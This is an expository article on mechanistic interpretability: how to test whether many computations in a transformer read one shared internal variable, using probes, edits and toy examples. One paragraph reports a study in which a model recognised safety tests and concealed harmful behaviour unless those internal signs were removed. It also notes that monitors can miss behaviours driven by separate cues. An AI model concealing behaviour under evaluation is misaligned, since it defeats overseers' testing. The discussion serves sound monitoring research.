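# Testing whether many computations in a neural network read one shared internal variable

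## Background: how a transformer stores a value and how later parts read it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers from the numbers inside it. One question is whether a network infers something once and reuses it. Given the sentence "I spent the summer in Marseille", a language model can go on to name the capital of the country, the language people speak there and the continent it is on. The country is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the network has to infer and that is not itself the output. The network may infer "France" once, hold it in one internal representation and draw all three answers from that. Or it may have learned separate associations from Marseille to Paris, to French and to Europe, with no common "France" in between. Both designs give the same answers, so researchers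 have to look at how information moves inside the network to tell them apart.

### The residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes its result back by simple addition:

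r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ)

Here r(ℓ) is the stream when it reaches layer ℓ, and Δ(ℓ) is what that layer adds. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so a vector that layer 10 writes is still there at layer 30 unless something in between adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, perhaps to free up room. One component can therefore write "France" into the stream once, and any number of later components can read it. The architecture allows this sharing but doesn't require it, because the stream has thousands of dimensions in a large model and layers can use different parts of it to send different information to different places.

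Attention heads are one of two kinds of component that write to the stream, and they move information between positions. A head reads from the stream of one token and adds a transformed version of what it read to the stream of a later token. In the Marseille example, heads have to carry information from the word "Marseille" to the end of the prompt, where the network produces its answer. A head computes which positions to read from separately from what to copy, so it can pass a value along or use it to determine which positions it reads from.

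MLP neurons (the name comes from "multi-layer perceptron") work within a single position. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, set out the standard formula, which goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Leaving out constant terms, neuron i takes the stream x and computes

H_i = σ(x · k_i)

and then adds H_i times v_i to the stream. The vector k_i holds the neuron's input weights, v_i holds its output weights, and σ is a nonlinear function that mostly suppresses low values. The dot product x · k_i measures how far the stream points along the input weights. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) the input weights appear as "readers" and the output weights as the "writer", and the same words work for larger components. A writer computes a value and adds it to the stream; a reader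 takes that value as input and changes its own output when the value changes.

For example, suppose the stream at the last position is x = 4d + η, where d is a direction of length one that stands for France and η is everything else. A neuron whose input weights have a dot product of 0.5 with d receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from the France part, plus whatever it picks up from η. If the total is high enough, the neuron adds its output vector to the stream, which might raise the score of "Paris". A second neuron with similar input weights might raise the score of "French". Each neuron would also have to respond to some sign of what the question is about, or the network would raise the score of "Paris" at every mention of France. Replacing 4d with the same amount of a China direction would remove the France input from both neurons at once.

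We can expect a value to sit in the same direction from one text to the next because a component's input weights are fixed after training. Anything the component picks up by a dot product has to lie along those weights, whether the text contains "France" or "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) formalized this as a theorem in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, then tested it by removing the linear reader. They trained a small transformer on division in clock arithmetic with 97 hours, replacing the usual linear output step with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear classifier trained on the same internal vectors reached only about 20%. In some other training runs, the linear classifier could use the network's format, so a nonlinear reader allows other formats but doesn't require them.

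However, the theorem covers only one reader at a time. The direction it guarantees depends on that reader's weights, so the components that produce "Paris" and those that produce "French" may use different directions. Finding out whether they share one requires an experiment.

### Features, probes and the gap between finding a value and showing its use

A feature is a direction or learned unit that responds to one recognisable property. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts a well-known case in which one feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet became active for the Golden Gate Bridge across many descriptions, several languages and images. Networks seem to hold more features than the stream has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) named this superposition and demonstrated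 it in very small networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this overlap causes interference, so a reading along the France direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active.

Researchers usually look for a value with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the value from the network's activations. To look for the country, a researcher would collect many prompts that each imply some country, record the stream at a chosen layer, and fit a linear map from those vectors to country names. If the map predicts the country accurately on new prompts, the country is available at that layer. A probe measures only availability, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this limit as well established.

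A network can store a value that its later layers never use. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a simple example in which the internal vector has two parts, one part holds the value, and the later layers read only the other. A probe on the whole vector can recover the value, even though the value has no effect on later computation.

Something close to this happens in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), probes could read many facts about a puzzle's state from the network's activations, but deleting the directions those probes had found did about as much damage as deleting random directions.

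In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) got a more graded result from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model instructed to give wrong true-or-false answers. They ranked features by how closely each lined up with a probe for truth, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on half of the data and tested on the rest, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. So a probe's most heavily weighted features are a poor guide to what the answer depends on, though clearly better than chance.

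Vectors can also influence a model's output when a linear probe can barely read the relevant value from them, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the value plays no part. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) is about an image model that counts objects. In its middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the final count even though a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layers, a probe could read the count accurately from those positions, but the vectors there no longer influenced the answer.

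To show that a network uses a value, researchers have to change the value and observe the effect on the output. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature affects the model's behaviour, but not how many separate computations normally depend on it.

### One state, or a separate rule for each question

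Here, a world model is an internal state that represents the situation a text describes and that the network uses to answer many different questions about it. A network with a world model of the Marseille text would work out the country, then use it to look up the capital, the language or the continent as needed.

Li and colleagues propose a formal definition that asks for somewhat less. Cut the network in two and call the activations at the cut z. These activations contain a world model if some simple function g, usually a linear one, maps z to a simplified description of the world. The world model is causal if that description also settles some aspect of the output:

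h(f₂(z)) = φ(g(z))

Here f₂ is the part of the network after the cut, h picks out the aspect of the output under study, and φ predicts that aspect from the simplified description alone. Further conditions rule out cases where an equally simple function could compute the description directly from the input or the output. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote favourable or unfavourable text depending on the value at which researchers fixed the neuron.

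A value can pass this test by affecting only one aspect of the output. A "France" value that determined only the capital would count as causal under the definition, even though the language and the continent could still come from separate rules. Showing that several answers depend on the same state takes more evidence.

Accuracy can't provide that evidence. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position perfectly from a lookup table, and few people would say the table has a model of the game.

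The alternative to a world model is a bag of heuristics, a collection of narrow rules that are each right in some cases and whose outputs add up to the network's answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used the phrase to describe how four language models do arithmetic such as 226 − 68. They found no component that carries out the subtraction. One neuron becomes active when the result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to the size of one of the numbers, to a pattern in the digits, or to the remainder of the result after division. The answer 158 gets the highest score because many of these rules each raise it slightly. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to some rule. They counted a match whenever more than 60% of the relevant prompts overlapped, so the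 labels are approximate.

In the country example, a bag of heuristics would have one link from "Marseille" to "Paris" when the word "capital" is nearby, another from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" under the same condition, and others for languages. With enough of these links, the network's answers about France would look well informed.

Real networks probably do some of both. Li and colleagues suspect so, citing networks trained on the board game Othello, which hold a readable board state but still rely on brittle rules. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls this "fractured understanding", in which competence is spread over fragments that are each reliable in their own area. If that is right, asking whether a network has a world model is too coarse, and it makes more sense to pick one variable and find out which answers use the same state.

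### What depends on the answer

If the state is shared, one measurement of it predicts many behaviours, and one edit changes them. The network's errors should also be consistent with each other. Suppose it mistakes a description of a town in Tunisia for one of France, and is asked for the capital, language and continent. With a shared state it should answer Paris, French and Europe, whereas with separate rules it might well answer Paris, Arabic and Africa. Consistent errors are only suggestive evidence of a shared state, however, because separate rules can all respond to the same misleading word.

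If different computations don't read the same internal variable, an edit to it may change the answer to one question and leave others unchanged. The clearest evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Researchers took eight short passages, each in a language that the text never named, and replaced the model's internal vector for that language with the vector for another. In one case, they replaced the Spanish vector with the French one. The model then identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence planted in it.

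Anyone who tried only the first two questions would have concluded that the edit changed the language for the whole model. A probe would not have exposed the mistake, because the name of the language was about equally readable in all the tasks. The experiment doesn't show what the continuation relied on. It may have been a second representation of the language that this edit missed, or many narrow rules about Spanish spelling and grammar.

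Monitoring has the same weakness, and the stakes can be higher. In the same study, researchers found internal signs that a model had recognised a safety test as a test, and removing those signs sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. If "this is a test" is one shared state, a monitor built on such a sign can reasonably be expected to cover every behaviour that depends on that state. But if the model's honesty and tool use respond to separate cues, a monitor that the developer has checked only against honesty could show nothing unusual while tool use changes.

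## Deciding what counts as one shared representation

The two simplest designs are one shared state and a separate rule for each question, but there are others. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish four arrangements in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*: Shared, Local, Mixture and Distributed.

### Four arrangements

In the shared arrangement, the network holds one representation of France, and the components that produce "Paris", "French" and "Europe" all take it as input. Ma and colleagues also require the network to form this representation in the same way whatever question follows, so that the question affects only how the components use it.

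In the local arrangement, each question has its own copy of the variable. Each copy is a separate representation, read by different computations, that a researcher can change separately. For example, the part of the network that names capitals would have one representation of France, and the part that names languages would have another.

In a mixture, some computations use a shared representation and others use private ones. A model's answers about France's capital and continent might depend on a shared representation of France, while its answer about the language depends on a private one. The Claude model that identified a Spanish passage as French but kept writing in Spanish may have had such a mixture.

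In the distributed arrangement, the value is spread across many parts of the network, and each computation reads a different subset of them, so there is no single place where a change would affect every answer in the same way.

Ma and colleagues choose among the four by asking which gives the shortest accurate description of the network's answers to later questions. As they acknowledge, the result holds only for the questions they tried, because a new question may have its own copy of the representation. A claim of sharing should therefore report the fan-out, which is the number and variety of readers that depend on the representation. Twenty neurons that all help to produce "Paris" are weaker evidence of sharing than three that help to produce the capital, the language and the continent.

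*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between unified and fractured representations. A representation is unified if the network encodes a concept once and reuses it, and fractured if disconnected pieces handle the same concept in different contexts. A fractured network is like software with slightly different versions of the same code pasted into many files.

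Their main example is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other to reproduce the picture using gradient descent, the standard training method. The skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the Picbreeder network and persists, but doesn't appear in the trained network until the output. Changing one particular weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while changing single weights in the trained network only distorts the picture.

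### Two networks that no probe can tell apart

The two skull networks look different inside, but two networks can have exactly the same activations and still differ in what their computations share.

Let z be a latent variable that is either +1 or −1, say +1 for France and −1 for China. Take four directions u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄, each of length one and all at right angles to each other, and suppose that the stream at some layer is

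h = z(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)

Four readers in later layers each answer a different yes-or-no question, and the right answer to each depends on the sign of z. In network A, all four read the same direction, u = (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)/2, which also has length one. Each reader computes the sign of

u · h = z(1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 2z

In network B, each reader k has its own direction uₖ and computes the sign of uₖ · h, which equals z. Both networks get every answer right.

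No probe can distinguish A from B, however complex it is, because a probe takes only h as its input and h is the same in both networks. A direction that gives the sign of z perfectly is easy to find, since every direction that has a positive dot product with u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ does so, including u and each of the four separate directions.

The most natural intervention also fails to tell the two networks apart. A researcher might average the activations for France, subtract the average for China and treat the resulting direction as the representation of the country. This direction points along u, and h is 2z times u, so reversing h along it reverses all of h. This flips all four answers in both network A and network B. In B, the edit changes four copies at once, so the result only looks like strong evidence of sharing.

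Reversing only the u₁ part produces different results in the two networks. The stream becomes z(−u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄). In network A, u · h changes from 2z to z and keeps its sign, so no answer flips. In network B, the first reader receives −z and its answer flips, while the other three still receive z. Reversing more parts gives the following pattern.

| Parts reversed | Input to every reader in A | Answers flipped in A | Answers flipped in B |
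|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2z | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1 | z | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 0 | undecided | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | −z | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | −2z | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The answers in A all change together, while the answers in B change one at a time. Whether answers change together is a better sign of sharing than how many flip, because reversing one part flips more answers in B, where nothing is shared, than in A.

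It also helps to measure the network's score for each answer. In network A, every reader gets a quarter of its input from u₁, so reversing u₁ halves the input to all four readers but flips none of their answers. Someone who checked only for flipped answers might conclude that nothing reads u₁. In a language model, the equivalent would be a drop in the scores of all the affected tokens, even if the top answer stayed the same.

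Reversing one part at a time and counting only flipped answers can mislead in another way. In another network, C, each reader adds up three of the four parts, leaving out the one with its own number. Reversing u₁ flips no answers, just as in network A. But reversing both u₁ and u₂ flips the third and fourth answers, because those readers now receive −z − z + z = −z, while the first and second still receive −z + z + z = z. Network C is a small example of the distributed arrangement. To distinguish it from A, a researcher has to edit combinations of parts or measure the strength of each answer. Reversing u₁ alone leaves the first reader's input in C at 3z and reduces the other three inputs to z, whereas in A all four inputs fall equally.

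Unlike in this example, nobody knows how to divide h in a trained network. There are infinitely many ways to split h into perpendicular parts, and a poor choice can hide the copies. For example, if a researcher edited network B along the direction halfway between u₁ and u₂, two answers would flip together and seem to share a representation.

Comparing the readers' input weights can help in deciding whether to count one representation or several. In network A, all the readers have the same input weights, while in network B their input weights are at right angles to each other. This comparison is harder in a large model, where a "reader" may consist of several components in different layers.

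A researcher can also look at what writes each part. Suppose four components write one part each, and the researcher switches off the one that writes u₁. Every reader in A then loses a quarter of its input, whereas in B one reader loses all of its input and the others lose nothing.

Separate writers also make natural experiments possible. If each writer relies on different clues, some texts will cause one writer to produce the wrong sign while the others produce the right one. When the first writer is wrong, the stream is z(−u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄) without any intervention, and A answers all four questions correctly while B gets one wrong.

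If a single component writes all four parts, the copies always match, and the two networks behave identically on every text. The answers in B then all depend on a single inference of the country, even though the readers pick it up along different directions. Whether to call this one representation or four depends on the purpose. An edit upstream, where the network still holds the country in one place, would change all four answers, but an edit or monitor that covers only u₁ would miss the other three copies.

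### Many writers can serve the same readers

How many components write a value is a separate question from how many depend on it. A bag of heuristics can write a state that every later part of the network uses.

The clearest example is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, summarise earlier work in which the network first updates an internal record of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. The network doesn't seem to produce this record with a tidy algorithm. One neuron in an early layer applies the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule covers only part of one row, and it is sometimes wrong because a move doesn't capture every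 occupied square next to it. Other components have to correct these errors and handle the rest of the board.

Many of the readers are narrow too. Singh and colleagues fitted short decision trees that predict a neuron's activation from the state of the board. In layer 5, which mostly finds legal moves, the trees explained over 70% of the variation in each of 913 neurons, out of 2,048. A typical rule checks whether a particular line of pieces makes a particular move legal.

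So OthelloGPT uses narrow rules to compute a shared board state and other narrow rules to read it. Finding narrow rules in a network therefore doesn't show that it lacks a shared state. The arithmetic neurons from the previous section are also narrow rules, but in the account of them, each neuron adds directly to the scores of possible answers, without a shared state that other computations could use.

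Switching off the A4 neuron would disturb a few squares in a few positions. This small effect would not show that the board state has little influence, because the experiment tests only one of the many components that write to the model's record of the board. To find out what the components that read the record share, a researcher has to change the record itself after all the writing is finished.

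### Values the prompt states and values the network infers

Wide fan-out is weak evidence of a shared representation if the prompt already contains the value. If a text includes the word "France", any attention head in any layer can read from that word's position. Hundreds of components may do so, each for its own narrow purpose, and they would all depend on one vector only because the word appears once. Replacing "France" with "China" in the prompt would change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent under all four arrangements, so this test can't distinguish them.

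A value that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer is more informative. For example, when a model computes (3 + 4) × 2 without writing out any steps, the natural method is to compute 7 first. If several later computations depend on a representation of 7, the network must have produced it and made it available to them.

Li and colleagues use a stricter criterion, calling a world model "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe could extract it directly from the input. They warn that inputs often contain more information than they seem to. Simple statistics about which words occur near each other already form a rough linear map of geography and of relations such as country to capital. A linear probe that finds places laid out like a map inside a language model may therefore have found structure that was already in the data.

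By this standard even the Marseille example is weak, because the word "Marseille" alone is enough to identify France. A description such as "the country that borders both Spain and Belgium" has a similar weakness. Neither name is enough alone, but a probe that added up the evidence from each would probably still choose France, since it is the only country that borders both. The colour of an Othello square is a better example because later moves flip pieces that earlier moves placed, so the colour depends on the order of the moves.

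Li and colleagues also suggest a control for cases where the input and the internal state are hard to compare. A researcher replaces the first part of the network with a random function and fits the same kind of probe to its output. If this probe works about as well as the one fitted to the trained network, the trained layers have added little, but if it fails, they have probably done some inference.

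Passing this control shows that the network computed the value, but showing that more than one computation uses it requires a separate test.

### Why a network might share a value, and why it might not

A shared representation reduces how much a network has to store. For example, a network might have to answer five questions about each of 200 cities in 20 countries, where every answer depends only on the country. If it links each city directly to its five answers, it needs 200 × 5 = 1,000 links. If it links each city to its country and each country to the five answers, it needs 200 + 20 × 5 = 300. Learning a new French city then takes one link instead of five.

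Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, points out that a model often retrieves facts before it has seen the question. When it reads the name "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and much else, although predicting the next word may require none of it. Many later circuits might use "basketball", and many other players' names should lead to it. If all of these circuits use the same direction for the concept, whichever direction that is, any circuit that writes it can supply any circuit that reads it.

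Nanda doesn't think this is the only possible design. An exception is when a circuit reads "basketball" only if one particular other circuit has produced it. That pair doesn't need the common direction and may use a private one. A private direction also takes up fairly little of the capacity of a stream with thousands of dimensions. Timing is another reason for copies, because a reader in layer 10 can't use a value that the network finishes computing in layer 20, so it may depend on an earlier, rougher version.

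There is some mathematical support for expecting a common variable. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, considered a system that receives noisy observations of a hidden point x in D dimensions and answers N yes-or-no questions about it. Question i asks whether

cᵢ · x > bᵢ

In two dimensions, each question is which side of a line the point x is on. Suppose the system gives the correct probability for every question. A probability near 0.5 means that its best estimate of x is close to the line, and a probability near 0 or 1 means that the estimate is far away. Each probability therefore gives the estimate's distance from one line, and enough of these distances determine the estimate. Vafidis and colleagues proved that if the observations are noisy, N is at least D and the questions cover every dimension, the system's internal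 state must contain the best estimate of x. With common output functions, a linear probe can approximately recover it. The noise is necessary because without it every probability would be 0 or 1, regardless of distance.

However, this guarantees only that the value is decodable, not that the computations share it. The proof reconstructs x from the answers, so it would also apply to a system that computed each answer in a separate, isolated part. A probe reading all the parts could still combine the distances to locate the point. Network B is a smaller example of the same problem.

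*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides similar evidence from experiments. Park trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The networks saw only the cities' ID numbers and the answers to the questions, never the coordinates. Networks that learned a single task arranged the cities internally in quite different ways. Those that learned two or three tasks had much more similar arrangements, even when they had no task in common, and a network that learned all seven arranged the cities roughly like a world map.

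Park's networks could not learn to decide whether two line segments cross when trained on that task alone, but they learned it when trained alongside any other task. He speculates that training on the other tasks produces coordinates that the networks can use for the crossing task. If so, this is an example of the efficiency argument, but confirming it would require intervening on the coordinates.

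Training doesn't always find the economical solution, as the skull networks show. Kumar and colleagues also give an example from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it answered 9 in all three trials. Asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They take this as a sign that the model used different procedures for different objects. That is possible, but three trials of one pair of questions are weak evidence, and a model with a single adding procedure could also make this error if it misread one of the bird counts. They add that larger models make fewer such errors, but that this doesn't show how those models compute their answers, since a fractured network can still answer perfectly.

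### From a shared value to a world model

Many different answers from a network may depend on one value that it inferred, but this sharing is neither sufficient nor necessary for the network to have a world model.

A shared state can be wrong, as in the earlier example of the Tunisian town, where the network's answers are consistent but all wrong. If the network often makes such mistakes, the state isn't a good representation of the situation, however many computations read it. A shared state can also be incomplete, and high fan-out for one variable doesn't show whether the network represents the others. A model of the Marseille text should include who travelled and when, as well as the country, and should keep these separate, so that changing the country changes the capital but not the traveller's name.

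Conversely, a sound model can have redundant copies. Network B answers every question correctly, and the four parts of its stream always carry the right value. It contains a world model as Li and colleagues define one, because a simple linear function of h gives z, and their definition doesn't require the network to store z in only one place. It fails their strictest test, causal completeness, which also requires z to predict what happens when a researcher modifies the internal state. After an edit to u₁ alone, no single value of z accounts for all four answers. This failure doesn't affect the network's accuracy as long as the copies agree.

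Freeborn reaches a similar view from philosophy. He holds that a system understands something if its internal model tracks real regularities, has stable links to the thing it represents and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if it allows a shorter description than a list of all the data and predicts better than chance. Understanding therefore comes in degrees. In his view, ideal scientific understanding brings everything under a few reusable principles, and deep learning systems mostly don't reach that ideal. A network with three good copies of the country would be less unified than a network with one, but it would still have a model.

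Fan-out is still evidence, mainly because it supports predictions about questions that nobody has tried. We would expect twelve different answers to follow one targeted edit if they all read a common state, but we would have no particular reason to expect this if the network answered each question by its own rule. If there is a common state, the answer to a thirteenth question will probably follow the edit too. How widely we can extend that prediction depends on how varied the first twelve questions are. If they are all about encyclopedia-style facts, the result is little evidence about whether the same state affects spelling or tone. Li and colleagues use the term "local world model" for the modest version of the claim, which holds only for a limited set of situations. They suspect that this is the most anyone can find in a general-purpose system.

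Animal psychologists have argued over the same inference. Chimpanzees may succeed at social tasks because they represent what others have in mind, or because they have learned many regularities about behaviour. *Snipping or Editing?* describes the philosopher Elliott Sober's proposal to give the animals two tasks and check whether success on one correlates with success on the other. The successes should correlate if one inner representation is a common cause of both. But they can also correlate for other reasons, such as general ability. With a neural network, researchers can change the suspected common cause directly.

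Sharing should also affect what happens when a network learns something new. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared small networks that all computed the absolute value of x, whose graph is a symmetric V. They built some by hand so that one set of weights controlled both sides of the V, and trained others from scratch. They then repeatedly retrained each network towards a different slope and back, using only positive values of x, and measured how much accuracy it lost on the negative side. The hand-built networks lost much less, because changing the slope on one side also changed it on the other, and changing it back restored both. But if the new slope was too far from the old one, retraining could break the shared structure.

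Park's city networks give a reason not to rely on this. After training a network on all seven tasks, he added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and taught them to the network mainly through one task. When that task was measuring angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks. When it was measuring distances, the network could use them only for distances. Training on distance together with another task often gave worse results than training on the better of the two alone, and the network represented the new cities outside the map it had made for the old ones. Park suggests that training on distance stores the new cities in "hidden spaces" that the other tasks don't read, though he describes the findings as correlational. If he is right, a network's tasks can share a map of the cities it learned first without sharing its representations of cities added later, so a test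 on the original cities would overstate how much the tasks share.

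## Choosing the questions and finding a candidate representation

Before examining the network, a researcher testing for sharing picks a latent variable, writes questions whose answers depend on it, and works out how each answer should change when the variable does. The researcher then looks for a direction inside the network that might represent the variable.

### The variable and its questions

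The variable should have more than two values. If the only options are France and China, an edit that merely damages the France representation could make the model answer as if the country were China. With twenty countries, an edit that inserts Japan has to produce Tokyo rather than one of nineteen other capitals, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

Having several values also makes it possible to write questions that group the values in different ways.

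| Country | Capital | Main language | Continent | Side of the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Berlin | German | Europe | Right |
| Austria | Vienna | German | Europe | Right |
| France | Paris | French | Europe | Right |
| Japan | Tokyo | Japanese | Asia | Left |

Replacing Germany with Austria should change only the capital. Replacing it with France should also change the language, and replacing it with Japan should change all four answers. An edit that merely disrupts the model's computation is unlikely to produce all three patterns.

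The researcher's labels also have to match the distinctions encoded in the network. OthelloGPT, for example, represents a square as the current player's or the opponent's, so linear probes for "black" and "white" perform poorly.

The question set should also include questions whose answers should stay the same after the edit. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide a good example in *RAVEL*. Their set covers 3,552 cities, with 150 prompt templates that ask for the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude or longitude. They generally keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, then replace part of one city's internal vector with part of another's and compute two scores. Cause is the share of target answers that change to the new city's value, and Iso is the share of other answers that stay the same. Copying the entire vector averaged only 40.5% across the two scores because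 it also changes facts that should have stayed the same, though it could look successful on Cause alone.

Huang and colleagues wanted to find a separate feature for each attribute, so they counted it as a fault if the language changed along with the country. In a test of sharing, the capital, language and continent should all change with the country, and the controls are questions whose answers don't depend on the edited country. For example, in the text "Ana, who grew up in Peru, spent the summer in Marseille", an edit might change the country from France to Japan. The model should still answer that the traveller is Ana, that she visited Marseille, and that the capital of the country she grew up in is Lima. The question about Lima detects an edit that makes the model answer "Tokyo" to every question about a capital. The question about Marseille detects an edit that changed the city as well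 as the country, in which case separate links from the city to each answer could produce the same results as a shared country variable.

The researcher should also hold some material back from the search. *RAVEL* has one split that reserves cities and another that reserves prompt templates. For testing sharing, reserving whole questions is most important. Suppose the network has two private copies of the country, one for capitals and one for languages, and the researcher searches for a direction that changes both answers. The search can return a direction that combines both copies, and the answers will then change together because the search selected for that. It is better to search using the capital question alone and save the language and continent questions for the test.

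### Why the question should come last

In a transformer that generates text, the vector at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. If the sentence about Marseille comes first, its vectors are identical whatever question follows, so an edit to them is the same for every question. If the question comes first, the network can look up the capital as soon as it reads "Marseille" and store "Paris" at that token.

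Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found that it makes a large difference whether the question comes before or after the list. They asked Llama-70B to pick an item from a list, such as the fruit. When the question came after the list, a small set of attention heads encoded which kind of item to pick. When the researchers copied this signal from a prompt about fruit into a prompt about vehicles, the model chose the fruit in the new list 86% of the time. The success rate fell almost to zero when the question came before the list.

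They suspected that the model was now marking the right item as it read the list. To test this, they gave one item the internal vectors it would have in a prompt where it was the right answer, and made sure no other item carried such a mark. When the question came first, the model chose the marked item even though it fitted neither question involved in the edit, but the mark had little influence when the question came last. A researcher who put the question first might therefore find a separate prepared answer for every question and wrongly conclude that the network never shares the underlying value.

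Even when the question comes last, the network can form a new representation while reading it, so it matters where the edit is made. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude called a Spanish passage French but continued it in Spanish. The researchers edited the vectors at the question's tokens but not those at the passage's tokens, so the continuation could still have drawn on the passage itself.

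### Questions that pass for the wrong reason

An edit can change the answers as predicted without a shared variable, for example when the supposed variable already contains the answer. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to predict which brackets can legally come next in a sequence. Removing a direction for nesting depth from the final vectors cut the share of fully correct sequences to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth for its type is above zero, so at this point the depth is almost the answer itself. Singh also passed the edited vectors only through the output step, so the experiment tested only one computation that reads the depth.

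Language models make this problem worse because, as Nanda noted, they often retrieve facts before the question appears. The vector at "Marseille" may already hold "Paris" and "French" as separate items, and copying the whole vector would move them together. It helps to include a question whose answer the model is unlikely to have stored in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has a good example, the first letter of a character count, which is "F" if the count is forty-six. For countries, the question could be how many letters the capital's name has.

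Questions can also share an answer word. "What language do they speak there?", "What nationality are the locals?" and "What kind of cuisine is it?" all have the answer "French", so an edit that raises the score of that one word passes all three tests. A similar problem arises if the prompt that supplies the new value asks for Japan's capital, because the copied vector may already contain the answer "Tokyo". If that prompt asks for Japan's currency and the model still answers "Tokyo" to a question about the capital, the swap can't simply have copied the other prompt's answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues take this precaution by making the original answer, the other prompt's answer and the predicted answer all different.

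Finally, the variable may be readable from the surface of the input. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed networks that predict the next frames of Atari games. It measured the probes' accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. In the game Breakout, a probe on a network called IRIS recovered the paddle's position with an R² above 0.99, but so did a probe on the raw pixels. The ball's horizontal position is more informative because a probe could recover it from the network (0.85) but not from the pixels (−1.31). But the part of IRIS that compresses each frame before the transformer processes it already reached 0.83, so the transformer added very little.

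For text, the equivalent check is to fit the same probe to the input words. The researcher can also find the direction using text that implies each country through rivers and landmarks, then test it on text that implies the country through food and historical events. A direction that only detects words for rivers should fail on the new cues.

### Probes, averages and learned features

The easiest direction to obtain is the weight vector of a linear probe. Using it assumes that the network reads the value along the same direction, which may not be true. A probe's weights are fitted to predict the value, so they may pick up something correlated with it, or give little weight to a direction that the network uses but that also carries a lot of unrelated variation. Zhang shifted IRIS's internal vectors along probe directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more. This shows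 that the directions affect the output, but not that they carry the ball's position, because Zhang measured the size of the change and not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

A difference of means, such as the average vector for Japan minus the average for France, is even simpler. It assumes that changing the country shifts the vector by about the same amount in the same direction in every context. Varied cues help because features specific to rivers or food tend to average out, as long as each kind of cue is equally common for both countries. Anything that always accompanies the country will remain in the difference, including every copy of the country information, as in network B from the previous section.

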